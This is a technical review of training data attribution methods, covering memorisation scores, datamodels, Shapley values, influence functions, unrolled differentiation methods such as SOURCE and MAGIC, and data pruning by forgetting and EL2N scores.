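Some of the pairs reflect how the dataset was put together more than how networks generalise. Where the influence exceeded 0.4, the two images were almost always near-duplicates or came from the same set of photographs. *Do We Train on Test Data?* (2019) had found 891 CIFAR-100 test images with duplicates in the training set, nearly all of them near-duplicates. A network that misclassified 26.1% of the full test set misclassified only 2.9% of those 891. But more than 80% of the influences that Feldman and Zhang selected were below 0.4, and most of those pairs looked alike without coming from the same set of photographs.

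### Changing the architecture and retraining only the last layer

Feldman and Zhang used a ResNet50, a standard image network of the time, for CIFAR-100 and ImageNet. They found largely the same memorised examples and high-influence pairs when they repeated the CIFAR-100 estimates with a smaller ResNet and two other architectures, Inception and DenseNet. The estimates differed more between architectures whose accuracy differed more. More accurate networks existed in 2020 (their ImageNet model reached about 73% accuracy), so the exact counts would probably differ for a much more accurate classifier.

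They also tried a shortcut that was 720 times faster than retraining the whole network. They trained one ResNet50 on all of CIFAR-100, then retrained only its last layer on each random subset. With the shortcut, 38 training images had a memorisation score above 0.25, compared with 18,099 under full retraining. The shortcut still produced 457 pairs with an influence above 0.15, but the images in most of those pairs did not look alike.

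Retraining only the last layer fails as a shortcut because the fixed layers have already learned from every training image, including those left out when training the last layer. The accuracies support this explanation, since the 4,000 last-layer models averaged 75.8%, almost the same as the network trained on all the data, while full networks trained on 70% of the data reached 72.3%. Measuring the effect of removing an example requires removing it from every stage of training that could have used it.

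### Replications and near-duplicates in text

Since most networks fit nearly all their training labels, an example's memorisation score is roughly one minus the probability that a network not trained on it labels it correctly. *Random Label Prediction Heads for Studying Memorization in Deep Neural Networks* (2026) recomputed the CIFAR-100 scores with another architecture, WideResNet-16-4, and found that they cluster around two values. The scores were uncorrelated with a different measure of memorisation, how accurately a network can learn an arbitrary label for each image. The paper concludes that Feldman and Zhang's score directly measures generalisation, and that a network could store less about individual images without changing how well it generalises. A high score means that a network can't reliably predict the example's label from the rest of the training set, but it doesn't measure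 how much detail the network has stored about the example.

Other replications use far fewer runs. *What is the role of memorization in Continual Learning?* (2025) allows a variance of up to 0.016 in its scores, or a standard error of about 0.13. *Memorizing Long-tail Data Can Help Generalization Through Composition* trained 100 models to add handwritten digits, each on a random 80% subset of data in which the digit 9 is rare. Each score compares the roughly 80 models trained on an example with the roughly 20 that were not, and measures the drop in loss instead of the gain in accuracy. Images containing a 9 had an average score of 2.41, with a standard deviation of 7.54 and a maximum of 80.38, so a few of them account for much of the average.

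The method also works on language models if the training set is small. In *Counterfactual Influence as a Distributional Quantity*, Meeus, Shilov and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned 1,000 copies of GPT-Neo 1.3B on random halves of a set of 1,500 questions with answers. Of these records, 1,000 were unique, and the other 500 were 100 questions that each appeared five times, once with the original answer and four times with one token of the answer changed. Including a record in training reduced the model's loss on it by an average of 1.41 if the record was unique, but only 0.50 if it had near-duplicates. By Feldman and Zhang's measure, the records with near-duplicates were therefore less memorised, yet the models reproduced their answers much more closely. Their average score on BLEU, a measure of overlap between texts, was 0.36, against 0.07 for the unique records.

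Measuring the influence of all the other training examples on a record reveals its near-duplicates. For a unique record, the largest influence was on average nine times the second largest, while for a record with near-duplicates it was only 1.3 times as large. Meeus and colleagues found the same pattern in 1,000 networks trained on subsets of CIFAR-10. One image had an influence of 0.6680 on itself, and a near-duplicate had an influence of 0.6681 on it.

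### Datamodels

The same kind of runs can also be used to predict what would happen if one removed a whole group of examples. Ilyas, Park and colleagues (2022), in *Datamodels*, describe each random subset of CIFAR-10 by a list of 50,000 ones and zeros, where zᵢ is 1 if the subset contains training image i. For one test image at a time, they fit the equation

predicted margin = θ₀ + Σ θᵢzᵢ.

The margin is the network's score for the correct class minus its highest score for a wrong class, so it is positive when the network is right. Each weight θᵢ estimates how much training image i adds to the margin, and the predicted effect of removing a group of images is the sum of their weights. The fit minimises the squared error plus a penalty on the sizes of the weights, and the penalty sets many of them to zero. The fit needs this penalty because there are so many weights. Without it, a datamodel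 fitted to 300,000 runs predicted new outcomes worse than one fitted to 10,000 runs with a well-chosen penalty.

Ilyas and colleagues trained 300,000 networks on random halves of CIFAR-10. They trained another 1.5 million on subsets of 10%, 750,000 on subsets of 20% and 600,000 on subsets of 75%. This was feasible because they used a small network, ResNet-9, which took 17 seconds to train on half the data. A machine with eight GPUs could train 40,000 of these networks a day.

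To test the datamodels, they drew new random halves of the training set, trained 100 networks on each and averaged the margins. The correlation between predicted and actual margins was above 0.99. That figure pools many test images, so it partly reflects differences in how easy the images are, but the linear relation also held for individual images.

Datamodels were fitted only to random subsets, so predicting the effect of deleting chosen examples from the full training set is a harder test. Ilyas and colleagues tried this with groups of 10 to 1,280 images, which they picked in five ways, including by visual similarity to the test image and by datamodel weight. The correlation between predicted and actual effects was 0.96 on CIFAR-10 and 0.90 on a dataset of satellite images.

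#### How few deletions change a prediction

Ilyas and colleagues then asked how many training images one has to delete before networks misclassify a given test image on average. They couldn't try every possible group, so they used the datamodel to choose which images to delete. For each of 300 random CIFAR-10 test images, they removed the 10, 20, 40 or more training images with the largest datamodel weights, retrained, and estimated how many deletions would bring the average margin down to zero.

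For about half the test images, deleting 250 or fewer training images, or 0.5% of the training set, was enough to cause misclassification. (The paper's introduction gives the number as under 200.) For a fifth, deleting fewer than 40 was enough. Retraining confirmed the misclassification for over 90% of the 300 test images. The best other selection method tested needed more than 600 deletions per image to get a fifth of the test images misclassified. Mislabelling training images is more effective than deleting them, and 35 wrong labels were enough for half the test set.

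Random deletions do far less damage than targeted ones. Networks trained on random halves of CIFAR-10 still reach about 90% accuracy, so they classify most test images correctly without the other 25,000 training images. Each damaging group is also specific to one test image. Deleting its 250 images need not noticeably change overall accuracy, and no single set of 250 would flip the predictions for half the test set.

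Leakage may explain part of this fragility. Ilyas and colleagues showed people CIFAR-10 test images next to the training images with the largest weights. For a tenth of the test images, most annotators judged that a training image showed the same scene. *Do We Train on Test Data?* had earlier used a stricter criterion and found duplicates for only 3.25% of the test set.

### Dividing the credit among interchangeable examples

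Datamodels are closely related to Feldman and Zhang's subsampling estimator. Ilyas and colleagues prove that with random halves and unlimited runs, the estimator's influences are proportional to the weights from an ordinary least-squares regression of correct answers on the subsets. In practice datamodels predicted outputs better, which they attribute to the penalty, the larger number of runs and the use of margins instead of right or wrong answers.

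The results of both methods depend on the size of the subsets. In one case that Ilyas and colleagues illustrate, a datamodel fitted to 10% subsets identified a group of near-duplicates of a test image that one fitted to 50% subsets had missed. As with the beach photographs, an example shows its effect only in runs where its substitutes are missing, and large subsets usually contain at least one of them. Small subsets, however, can miss the effect of an example that works only in combination with another, because the two seldom appear together.

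The Shapley value, a rule from game theory for dividing the proceeds of cooperation, avoids choosing one size by averaging over all of them. Let V(S) be the performance of a model trained on the set S. The Shapley value of example i is

φᵢ = (1/n) Σₖ average of [V(S with i) − V(S)],

where k runs from 0 to n − 1 and each average covers all the subsets S of k examples that don't contain i. *Data Shapley* (2019) proposes it as a fair way to value data, and argues that the leave-one-out effect is not fair. The values of all the examples add up to the difference in performance between the full training set and an empty one, so interchangeable examples share their joint effect equally.

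The table shows the credit each of several interchangeable photographs would receive if any one of them alone could produce the total effect of 1.

| Interchangeable photographs | Leave-one-out | 70% subsets | 50% subsets | 10% subsets | Shapley value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 0.30 | 0.50 | 0.90 | 0.50 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.81 | 0.33 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.00002 | 0.002 | 0.39 | 0.10 |

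Only the Shapley values in each row add up to 1. For ten photographs, the weights in the 50% column add up to 0.02 and those in the 10% column to 3.9, so either sum is a very poor estimate of the effect of deleting all ten.

Feldman and Zhang describe their estimate as closely related to the Shapley value when the subsets contain half the data, because nearly all possible subsets are about that size. But giving every subset the same weight defines the Banzhaf value, another rule from game theory. The Shapley value instead gives every subset size the same weight, so a tenth of the weight goes to training sets less than a tenth as large as the original. This weighting may be appropriate for dividing a payment, but it is less informative about a model trained on the full set.

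The Shapley value is also slow to compute and sensitive to noise. Jia, Dao and colleagues (2019) note in *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value* that computing it exactly often takes exponential time, and they develop approximations. In an experiment in *Data Banzhaf* (2022), randomness in training changed the Shapley ranking of examples so much that the average rank correlation was 0.04, compared with 0.86 for Banzhaf values.

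#### Datamodels with interactions

A linear datamodel gives each example one weight regardless of what else is in the training set, so it cannot represent interchangeable examples exactly at any subset size. Heidari, Arefin and colleagues (2026), in *Tensor Network Datamodels for Training Data Attribution*, fitted datamodels in which the effect of one group of examples can depend on many others. They tested these models on an artificial reasoning task with 24 groups of training data, where some groups taught the same step and a question required several different steps. After 1,024 training runs, the linear datamodel had a normalised squared error of 0.67 on new subsets, compared with 0.07 for the best of the new models. When they removed every group that taught a particular step, the new approach predicted the effect with about half the linear model's error.

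The gain is smaller on tasks not designed to contain such strong interactions. When the language model Qwen2-7B was fine-tuned on facts about sport and music, the linear datamodel explained 58% of the variation between subsets and a single tensor model explained 67%. For news classification, Heidari and colleagues report that simpler alternatives often did as well or better, depending on the number of runs. *Efficient Estimation of Kernel Surrogate Models for Task Attribution* (2026) divided 50,000 training images into 50 random groups of 1,000 and also found that non-linear models fit better than linear ones.

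These results are compatible with the good fit of linear datamodels on CIFAR-10. A random half of 50,000 images almost always includes some members of any large group, so predicting outcomes for random halves barely tests whether effects are additive. Experiments that include or remove whole groups test this directly.

### Whether small models give the same answers as large ones

Training thousands of copies of a large language model takes too much compute, so researchers often run such experiments on small models and assume that the results carry over. Khaddaj, Engstrom and Mądry (2025) tested this assumption in *Small-to-Large Generalization* by training language models with 40 million to 760 million parameters on ten training sets, including books, Wikipedia, Markdown files and text chosen by selection algorithms. They checked whether the training sets that gave a small model a low loss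 on a test also did so for the largest model.

Models with 57 million parameters, trained with 175 times less computation than the largest models, mostly ranked the training sets much as the largest did. This was true even on some multiple-choice tests where the small models did no better than guessing, because their loss still varied with the training data. The smallest models, which used 370 times less computation, did not reliably predict the largest models' results on two of the six tests, SQuAD and TriviaQA, which both test factual question answering. Agreement was also weaker for single test questions than for averages, especially on SQuAD.

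The ten training sets differed greatly, and one consisted of text that an algorithm had selected because it harmed performance. Small models may be less reliable for choosing between nearly identical training sets, and the experiment provides little evidence about single examples. Khaddaj and colleagues studied single examples in image classifiers, estimating their influence from gradients instead of retraining without each one. They scored the estimates by the linear datamodelling score (LDS), the rank correlation between predicted and actual outputs of models retrained on different subsets. On ImageNet, estimates from the largest network had an LDS of 0.21 for predicting that network's own outputs, and estimates from networks up to 1,000 times smaller still had at least 0.19. The small networks were nearly as useful as the large one, but even the large one's estimates predicted little of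 the variation between subsets. Better estimates might reveal differences between small and large networks that these scores are too noisy to detect.

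## Estimating an example's effect from gradients

Gradient-based methods replace thousands of retraining runs with one or a few, and use calculus to predict the effect of giving an example slightly less weight. The ImageNet estimates that Khaddaj and colleagues tested, which had an LDS of about 0.2, were gradient-based. Most gradient-based estimates for neural networks have been similarly weak because of how researchers derive them.

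### The influence function

Let J(θ) be the average loss over n training examples for a model with weights θ, and let L(z, θ) be its loss on one example z. Reducing that example's weight by ε means minimising

J(θ) − ε L(z, θ).

Setting ε to 0 gives ordinary training, and setting it to 1/n deletes the example. At the minimum θ(ε) the gradient is zero:

∇J(θ(ε)) − ε ∇L(z, θ(ε)) = 0.

Differentiating this equation with respect to ε, at ε = 0, gives H θ′(0) = ∇L(z, θ*). Here θ* stands for the trained weights and H for the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of J at θ*. The weights therefore start to move at the rate H⁻¹∇L(z, θ*). Extrapolating to ε = 1/n and applying the chain rule gives the estimated removal effect on a measurement f:

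f(θ*) − f(θ₋z) ≈ −(1/n) ∇f(θ*)ᵀ H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ*),

where θ₋z are the weights after training without z. This is the influence function. For least squares it equals the first-order estimate, which was far too small for the high-leverage point.

The inverse Hessian accounts for the rest of the training set. Suppose the loss has a curvature of 10 along one direction in weight space and 0.1 along another. If two examples have gradients of the same size, one in each direction, the second moves the weights 100 times as far, because moving them along the high-curvature direction would raise the loss on the other examples much more. A score that only multiplied the training and test gradients would leave out this difference.

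The derivation assumes that J has a single minimum, with positive curvature in every direction, and that training reached it. Logistic regression with a penalty on the weights meets these conditions, and influence functions predict its retraining results well. Neural networks have many minima, and developers usually stop training before reaching one. The Hessian can then have zero or negative eigenvalues, so its inverse may not exist, or may give a direction that raises the loss. The Hessian is also very large, with 10¹⁴ entries for a network with 10 million weights.

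Practitioners therefore change the formula. They add a damping term λ to the diagonal of the matrix, which limits movement along flat directions. They also replace H with the Gauss-Newton matrix G, which keeps only a part of the curvature that cannot be negative for the usual losses. (Bayesian influence functions avoid the inverse altogether by sampling weights near the trained ones.)

Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020), in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*, tested the estimates on datasets ranging from Iris, a small table of flower measurements, to ImageNet. The estimates were fairly accurate for small, shallow networks but still often wrong for deep and wide ones such as ResNet-50. Their accuracy also depended on the weight decay (a penalty on large weights), the method of approximating the inverse and the choice of test point.

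### What the estimate means for a neural network

Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022), in *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, split the mismatch between influence functions and leave-one-out retraining into five parts. Retraining starts from fresh random weights and may reach another minimum, whereas the influence function describes a small move from the trained weights. Damping penalises distance from those weights. A network that stopped training early would also keep changing with further training, even with no examples removed. The other two parts are calculation errors, which come from treating a curve as a straight line and from approximating the inverse. In most of the networks they tested, these two errors were at least ten times smaller than the rest of the mismatch.

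The practical formula is therefore a fairly accurate answer to another question. Bae and colleagues call the quantity it estimates the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF). It gives the weights that minimise

(1/n) Σᵢ Dᵢ(θ, θˢ) − ε L(z, θ) + (λ/2)‖θ − θˢ‖²,

where θˢ are the weights at which training stopped. The term Dᵢ is a Bregman divergence. It takes the loss on example i as a function of the model's output and measures how far this loss lies above its tangent at the original output. For squared error it is simply proportional to the squared change in the prediction. The last term penalises changes to the weights.

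At ε = 0, the divergence and the penalty are both zero at θˢ. Neither can be negative, so θˢ is a minimum whether or not training had converged. The matrix of second derivatives there is G + λI. Repeating the derivation above with this objective gives (G + λI)⁻¹∇L(z, θˢ), the formula practitioners already used. *Steering by Influence* (2026) also notes that replacing the Hessian with the damped Gauss-Newton matrix gives the exact influence for a different objective.

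The PBRF describes what happens if the model fits one example less well while its other predictions and its weights stay close to what they were. Bae and colleagues argue that this is enough for many purposes, such as finding mislabelled examples. It is less suited to explaining why training settled on one general rule over another. In the earlier arithmetic with 1,000 photographs, deleting five photographs of cows on beaches made the background rule more probable than the outline rule. The PBRF could easily miss that switch, because it starts from a model that already uses outlines and it penalises changes to that model's predictions.

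### Checking an estimate by retraining

Leave-one-out retraining is an obvious but noisy check on these estimates. In *Revisiting the Fragility of Influence Functions*, Epifano, Ramachandran and colleagues (2023) re-examined the fragility experiments and the procedures researchers use to validate influence functions. Bae, Lin and colleagues (2024), in *Training Data Attribution via Approximate Unrolled Differentiation*, cite this paper among several on the limits of using leave-one-out results to test attribution methods.

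The LDS uses groups of examples instead. For each random subset, the attribution method predicts the retrained model's output on a test example by adding up the scores of the examples in the subset. The LDS is the rank correlation between these predictions and the actual outputs, usually averaged over many test examples. An LDS of 1 means the method ranked the subsets perfectly, and unrelated scores would average 0.

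Seed noise limits the score a method can reach. If the choice of subset and the seed contribute equally to the variance of a single run's output, a perfect prediction of each subset's average output correlates at only about 0.71 with single runs. Averaging ten runs per subset raises this limit to about 0.95. Bae and colleagues therefore retrained up to 100 times on each of 100 subsets. When each subset lacked only one training example, the scores of all the methods they tested still dropped sharply, as expected when the effect is small compared with the noise.

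Linear datamodeling scores (LDS) from different papers are hard to compare because some papers delete half the training set and others 1%, and some average over seeds while others fix one. A high LDS also doesn't mean the predicted effects are the right size, because the score depends only on their ranking, which would stay the same if they were all multiplied by a thousand.

### Approximating the curvature

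EK-FAC (eigenvalue-corrected Kronecker-factored approximate curvature) makes the damped Gauss-Newton matrix small enough to invert. It treats each layer separately and builds that layer's part of the matrix from two much smaller ones, which describe the layer's inputs and the gradients at its outputs. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 1,000 outputs, that part would have 10¹² entries if stored in full, while the two small matrices have 10⁶ each. EK-FAC then corrects the estimated curvature along each direction. *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023) applied the damped Gauss-Newton approach to large language models.

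TRAK (Tracing with the Randomly-projected After Kernel) treats the network's output as a linear function of its weights near the end of training, and calculates influence for that linear model. To save memory, it compresses every gradient by random projection, which roughly preserves the inner products between gradients. Averaging over several trained networks improves the estimates. Once TRAK has stored the compressed training gradients, each new test example takes little computation to evaluate.

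Both methods normally use only finished models, so they can't show whether a training example came early or late, or which of two training stages it belonged to.

### Following the training path

TracIn uses checkpoints, which are copies of the model saved during training. At each checkpoint, it takes the dot product of the gradient of the test loss and the gradient of the training example's loss, then multiplies the result by the learning rate (the size of the training steps). The sum over checkpoints estimates how much the steps taken on that example lowered the test loss at the time. It ignores how later training altered that change, so its relation to the removal effect is unclear.

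Unrolled differentiation accounts for how later training steps change the effect of an earlier one. If one step displaces the weights by d, the next step of ordinary gradient descent changes this displacement to (I − ηH)d, where η is the learning rate and H is the current Hessian. With a learning rate of 0.1, a displacement along a direction of curvature 1 shrinks by 10% per step, so only about 0.003% remains after 100 steps, whereas 99% remains along a direction of curvature 0.001. Early examples therefore affect the final model mainly through directions that later data barely constrain.

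Calculating this for every step requires the Hessians of the whole run. SOURCE, the method that Bae and colleagues propose, divides training into a few segments and treats the average gradient and Hessian as constant within each. In one segment of K steps, an example's gradient along a direction of curvature σ contributes in proportion to

(1 − e^(−ηKσ)) / σ,

which is close to 1/(σ + λ) with λ = 1/(ηK). This is the damped influence function again. The damping term, which practitioners otherwise tune by hand, reflects how far training had time to move along flat directions.

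With three segments and six checkpoints, SOURCE had a higher LDS than TracIn, TRAK and EK-FAC influence functions on every task when each method used a single training run. With ten runs per method, it did best on every task except CIFAR-10. Its advantage was clearest where the usual assumptions fail. In one test, networks were trained for only three epochs on partly corrupted data, and influence functions did worse than even TracIn. In another, networks were trained on one dataset and then a second, and the goal was to estimate how the first had affected the final model. SOURCE could trace the first dataset's effect through the later training, but influence functions had to treat the two datasets as one.

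Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *How Faithful Is Trajectory-Based Data Attribution?*, looked for the remaining errors in these methods. They removed an example from a single update, let the rest of the run proceed as before, and compared the measured effect with the estimate. The largest avoidable error came from the standard formulas' assumption of plain gradient descent. Most modern models instead use AdamW, which keeps running averages of past gradients and scales each weight's step separately. Accounting for AdamW raised the rank correlation between estimated and measured effects from 0.48 to 0.84 for GPT-2 at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵, and from 0.33 to 0.67 for Llama 3.2-1B at 5 × 10⁻⁷.

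Most of the remaining error came from the first-order approximation, and it grew with the learning rate and the number of training steps left. For a small network on MNIST, the corrected method reached 0.79 at a learning rate of 10⁻⁵ but only about 0.2 at 10⁻³. Estimates were also worse for examples early in training than for later ones, so it is risky to compare the two groups by their scores. Deng and colleagues derived an indicator of the error in each example's estimate that needs no retraining. On MNIST, its rank correlation with the true error was between 0.83 and 0.89.

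### MAGIC: differentiating through the whole run

Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, calculate the derivative exactly. They give every training example a weight wᵢ in the loss, equal to 1 in normal training and 0 after deletion, and let f(w) be a measurement of the finished model. The prediction for any other set of weights is

f(w) ≈ f(1) + Σᵢ (wᵢ − 1) ∂f/∂wᵢ,

with all the derivatives taken at full weight.

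Computing each derivative requires differentiating through every update of the training run. An algorithm called REPLAY starts with the gradient of f at the final model and works backwards. At each step, it calculates how a small change in the weight of each example in that minibatch would have altered f, and adds the result to that example's score. It then computes the gradient of f with respect to the model and the optimiser's running averages as they were before that step. Keeping every intermediate state would take too much memory, so REPLAY stores a few and recomputes the others. For a run of T steps, this takes on the order of T log T extra steps and memory for about log T states.

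#### The need for smooth training

A derivative predicts the effect of deleting an example only if the final model changes smoothly with the example's weight. Doubling a small change in that weight should roughly double the effect on f. With many standard training procedures, the effect changes erratically as the weight changes, so even an exact derivative at one point is a poor guide to nearby points. Ilyas and Engstrom therefore use modified procedures. With the Adam optimiser, for example, they add a small constant under a square root to keep the derivatives from becoming extremely large.

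A simpler fix is to train normally for a few hundred steps and treat the resulting model as the starting point, but the method then ignores the effect of data seen in those steps. Both fixes change the learning algorithm, so MAGIC's accuracy on the smooth version doesn't show that the same examples matter as much in the original algorithm.

#### Seed noise and the choice of a fixed run

For a prediction f̂(w), averaging over seeds splits the expected squared error into two parts:

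E[(f̂(w) − f(w))²] = (f̂(w) − E[f(w)])² + Var[f(w)].

A better attribution method can reduce the first part. The second is seed noise, which no method can predict from the training data alone. Suppose deleting some photographs raises the average loss on a test photograph of a cow from 0.50 to 0.52, while the loss varies between seeds with a standard deviation of 0.10. A method that correctly predicts the new average of 0.52 would still typically miss the loss from a single run by about 0.10.

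Ilyas and Engstrom eliminate the second part by fixing the initial weights, the data order and every other random choice. They then estimate how one particular model would have turned out with different data, which is the right approach for explaining a model that already exists. The removal effect defined earlier is an average over seeds, so estimating it with MAGIC requires repeating the calculation for several runs.

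#### Results

Ilyas and Engstrom deleted random 1% subsets of the training set and retrained with everything else fixed. For ResNet-9 on CIFAR-10, MAGIC's predictions had an LDS of 0.96, against 0.25 for existing methods. For Gemma-2B, a language model they fine-tuned on instructions and tested on multiple-choice questions, the LDS was 0.97, while existing methods did no better than chance. They scored only the fine-tuning examples, so the result doesn't cover Gemma's pretraining data. MAGIC also predicted the size of the changes caused by the deletions almost exactly, whereas TRAK and EK-FAC got the order of magnitude wrong.

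The comparison somewhat favours MAGIC, which uses the details of the particular run it has to predict, while TRAK and EK-FAC don't. Still, the gap is very large, and a separate implementation reproduced it. In *Bergson*, Quirke, Jaburi and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned GPT-2 on Wikipedia text and retrained it 400 times to check four methods on 50 test passages. TrackStar, the last method in the table, is an influence-function method that compresses gradients to handle very large datasets.

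| Method | What it uses | LDS |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC | Every training step | 0.983 |
| SOURCE | A few checkpoints | 0.387 |
| EK-FAC | The final model | 0.257 |
| TrackStar | The final model, with compressed gradients | 0.184 |

### Attribution to a distribution of runs

An effect that MAGIC finds in one run may be absent from another. Mlodozeniec and colleagues predict the whole distribution of outputs across runs, including its spread. They train several models with different seeds and use unrolled differentiation to estimate how each would have turned out without a given example. They can then compare the outputs with and without the example by their means, their variances, or the Wasserstein distance, which measures how far the values in one collection would have to move to match the other. On MNIST, they picked out training images expected to greatly change the variance of a prediction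 but hardly change its mean, and retraining confirmed this.

They also prove, under assumptions that don't include a convex loss, that the results of unrolled differentiation approach the influence function as training gets longer. This gives another justification for influence functions, and may help explain why they are somewhat useful for networks that violate the assumptions of the original derivation.

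### Many test examples at once

For a single test example on CIFAR-10, MAGIC took about 15 minutes on one GPU, three to five times as long as training the network, while TRAK and EK-FAC were 20 to 100 times slower. But MAGIC has to go back through training separately for every test example, whereas the computation needed for the other two methods hardly grows with the number of test examples.

*Data Attribution via Sketched Metadifferentiation* (Chen, Golubovic and colleagues, 2026) introduces SPELL, a method that reduces this computation. Because differentiation is linear, one backward pass can calculate the training set's influence on any weighted combination of test losses. SPELL does this for a small number of combinations, then reconstructs an estimate for each test example from the results.

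Using fewer backward passes makes the scores much less accurate. For 500 CIFAR-10 test images and random 1% deletions, all 500 backward passes gave an LDS of 0.91, while SPELL reached 0.34 with 50 passes and 0.45 with 100. Random combinations reached 0.25 with 50 passes. For a 92-million-parameter language model fine-tuned on short stories, the LDS was 0.995 with all 500 passes, 0.39 with 50 and 0.55 with 100. An experimenter who needs accurate scores for a few behaviours would do better to run MAGIC on each of them, or on their average if a single score for all of them is enough.

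### Large and chosen deletions

All these methods estimate the effect of removing a group by adding up its members' scores. Even with exact derivatives, the sum can become less accurate as the group grows. Chen and colleagues found that MAGIC's LDS on CIFAR-10 fell from 0.91 to 0.78 when they deleted 5% of the training set instead of 1%. It stayed above 0.99 for the language model, so the rate of decline depends on the task. Ilyas and Engstrom also report lower scores as the deleted share rises to 20%.

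A method that is accurate on random deletions may not be accurate on chosen groups of the same size. A random 1% of a training set contains, on average, only 1% of any set of similar examples, so random deletions seldom remove several interchangeable examples together. In the photograph example, a random deletion of ten of the 1,000 would include the five cows on beaches needed to switch rules only about once in two million draws. A method could therefore have an almost perfect LDS without ever being tested on the deletion that matters most for OOD accuracy.

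Gunn (2026) argues in *How to sketch a learning algorithm* that there are theoretical reasons to expect a limited error from adding up scores when deletions are random, but that these don't apply to the worst case, and that many important uses involve removing closely related examples, such as all the work of one artist. The duplicated point in the least-squares example showed how large the error can be when related examples are removed together.

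Additive scores can still be accurate when the deleted examples are deliberately chosen rather than random, as the datamodels for CIFAR-10 showed. Quirke and colleagues used MAGIC to choose which tokens to delete for a 7-billion-parameter model fine-tuned partly on biology text. Removing the 10% of tokens with the most influence on a biosecurity test raised the test loss by 0.062, compared with 0.003 for a random 10%. MAGIC had clearly found tokens that mattered, but this comparison doesn't test whether its scores predicted how much removing them together would raise the loss.

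*A Bayesian Information-Theoretic Approach to Data Attribution* instead scores groups directly, by how much uncertainty about a prediction would increase if the whole group were missing. Its practical version picks examples one at a time, choosing whichever most reduces the uncertainty left by those already picked, so a near-duplicate of an earlier pick adds little. However, the score depends only on the inputs, not their labels, and doesn't distinguish helpful examples from harmful ones.

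Gunn keeps the higher-order terms that the first-order approximation drops. The second-order terms describe how the effect of one example depends on the weight of another. Storing them for every pair of 50,000 examples would take 2.5 billion numbers for a single measurement. Gunn's method compresses them by varying all the example weights together in random directions and carrying derivatives of several orders through training. The stored results can then predict how deleting any small group of examples would affect a test, even one chosen after training.

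The computation required grows roughly with the inverse square of the permitted error, so halving the error takes about four times as much. The guarantee also requires the higher-order terms to shrink quickly, which Gunn calls stability. Gunn found stability in a small set of experiments with microgpt, a minimal language model. If a few deletions can switch a model from one rule to another, the higher-order terms may shrink too slowly for the method to be accurate.

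## Removing easy, hard or duplicate examples

Data pruning usually needs only one score per training example, whereas gradient-based methods give each example a separate score for each test result. The experimenter ranks the training set by a property such as difficulty, deletes one end of the ranking, retrains, and measures accuracy on ordinary test data. The usual aim is to save computation, but the result also shows how much the deleted kind of example contributes to in-distribution accuracy. Because these experiments delete between a tenth and half of the data, a few runs can reveal effects that leave-one-out retraining would miss.

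### Forgotten examples and early errors

Toneva, Sordoni and colleagues (2018), in *An Empirical Study of Example Forgetting during Deep Neural Network Learning*, counted forgetting events, in which a network classifies a training example correctly on one pass through the data and wrongly on the next. An example is unforgettable if the network learns it and never gets it wrong again. About 31% of CIFAR-10 images were unforgettable in all five runs, compared with 92% of MNIST digits.

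They then deleted images from CIFAR-10, starting with the least forgotten, and retrained a ResNet18 from scratch. Deleting 30% of the images hardly changed its accuracy, and deleting 35% lowered it by less than 0.2 percentage points. Random deletions lowered accuracy much faster. The ranking also worked for another architecture, as a WideResNet did nearly as well without the 30% of images that the ResNet18 had forgotten least.

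Toneva and colleagues compare forgettable examples to support vectors. The analogy is loose because, unlike in a support vector machine, removing the other examples could still change individual predictions even though average accuracy stays about the same.

The most forgotten images are not always the most useful. When Toneva and colleagues deleted blocks of 5,000 images from different parts of the ranking, the damage grew with the number of forgetting events but shrank again near the top of the ranking. Wrong labels are a likely reason, because after the team randomly changed 20% of the labels, the most forgotten examples were mislabelled, and no mislabelled example was unforgettable.

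Counting forgetting events takes a large part of a training run. Paul, Ganguli and Dziugaite (2021), in *Deep Learning on a Data Diet*, proposed a score that needs only a few epochs, the error L2-norm or EL2N:

EL2N = E‖p(x) − y‖.

Here p(x) lists the predicted probability of each class, y has a 1 for the labelled class and 0 for the others, and the average is over several networks (they used ten). If a network gives a photograph of a cow probabilities of 0.9 for "cow" and 0.1 for "horse", the error vector is (−0.1, 0.1) and its length is 0.14. If the probabilities are instead 0.2 and 0.8, the length is 1.13.

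The justification comes from analysing a single gradient step. Leaving an example out of the step changes the rate at which any other example's loss falls by at most a constant times the size of the omitted example's gradient. EL2N approximates that size after a few epochs, so a low score limits how much an example can affect that step. An example with a high score may still have little effect, because large gradients can cancel out. The bound also doesn't cover a whole training run.

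Using this score, Paul and colleagues deleted the easier half of CIFAR-10 and slightly improved test accuracy. On CIFAR-100, they deleted a quarter of the images and lost at most about one percentage point. As with forgetting, the highest-scoring images were less useful. When they kept only 40% of CIFAR-10, they got the best results by leaving out roughly the 500 highest-scoring images, and more than that after they randomised a tenth of the labels. Accuracy fell sharply at extreme levels of pruning, perhaps because the hardest images alone no longer cover every subpopulation.

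Paul and colleagues originally reported that a score called the average gradient norm could identify important examples before any training. *Does "Deep Learning on a Data Diet" reproduce?* (2023) traced that result to a software bug. Paul and colleagues corrected their paper, and its main findings did replicate.

### Why easy examples are worth keeping when data are scarce

These experiments started from fairly large datasets. Sorscher, Geirhos and colleagues (2022), in *Beyond neural scaling laws*, argue that whether it is better to delete the easy or the hard examples depends on how much data there is to begin with. Their theory uses a teacher and a student, both linear classifiers. The teacher has a weight vector T of length 1. It labels each random input x, a list of N numbers, with y, the sign of T·x. The student has to recover T from the labelled examples. An example's margin, y(T·x),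 is its distance from the teacher's boundary, so hard examples have small margins.

A simplified student, which just adds up the vectors yx, shows why easy examples help when data are scarce. The part of each vector that points along T is equal to the margin, and the rest is noise. If the student has αN examples with an average margin of m, the cosine of its angle to the teacher is

m√α / √(1 + αm²),

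and its error rate is that angle divided by 180°. Suppose pruning halves the dataset and leaves a tenth as many examples as dimensions, so α = 0.1. The average margin is 0.80 for a random half, 1.27 for the easier half and 0.33 for the harder half. The error rates are then 42%, 38% and 47%. With so little data, a hard example contributes mostly noise.

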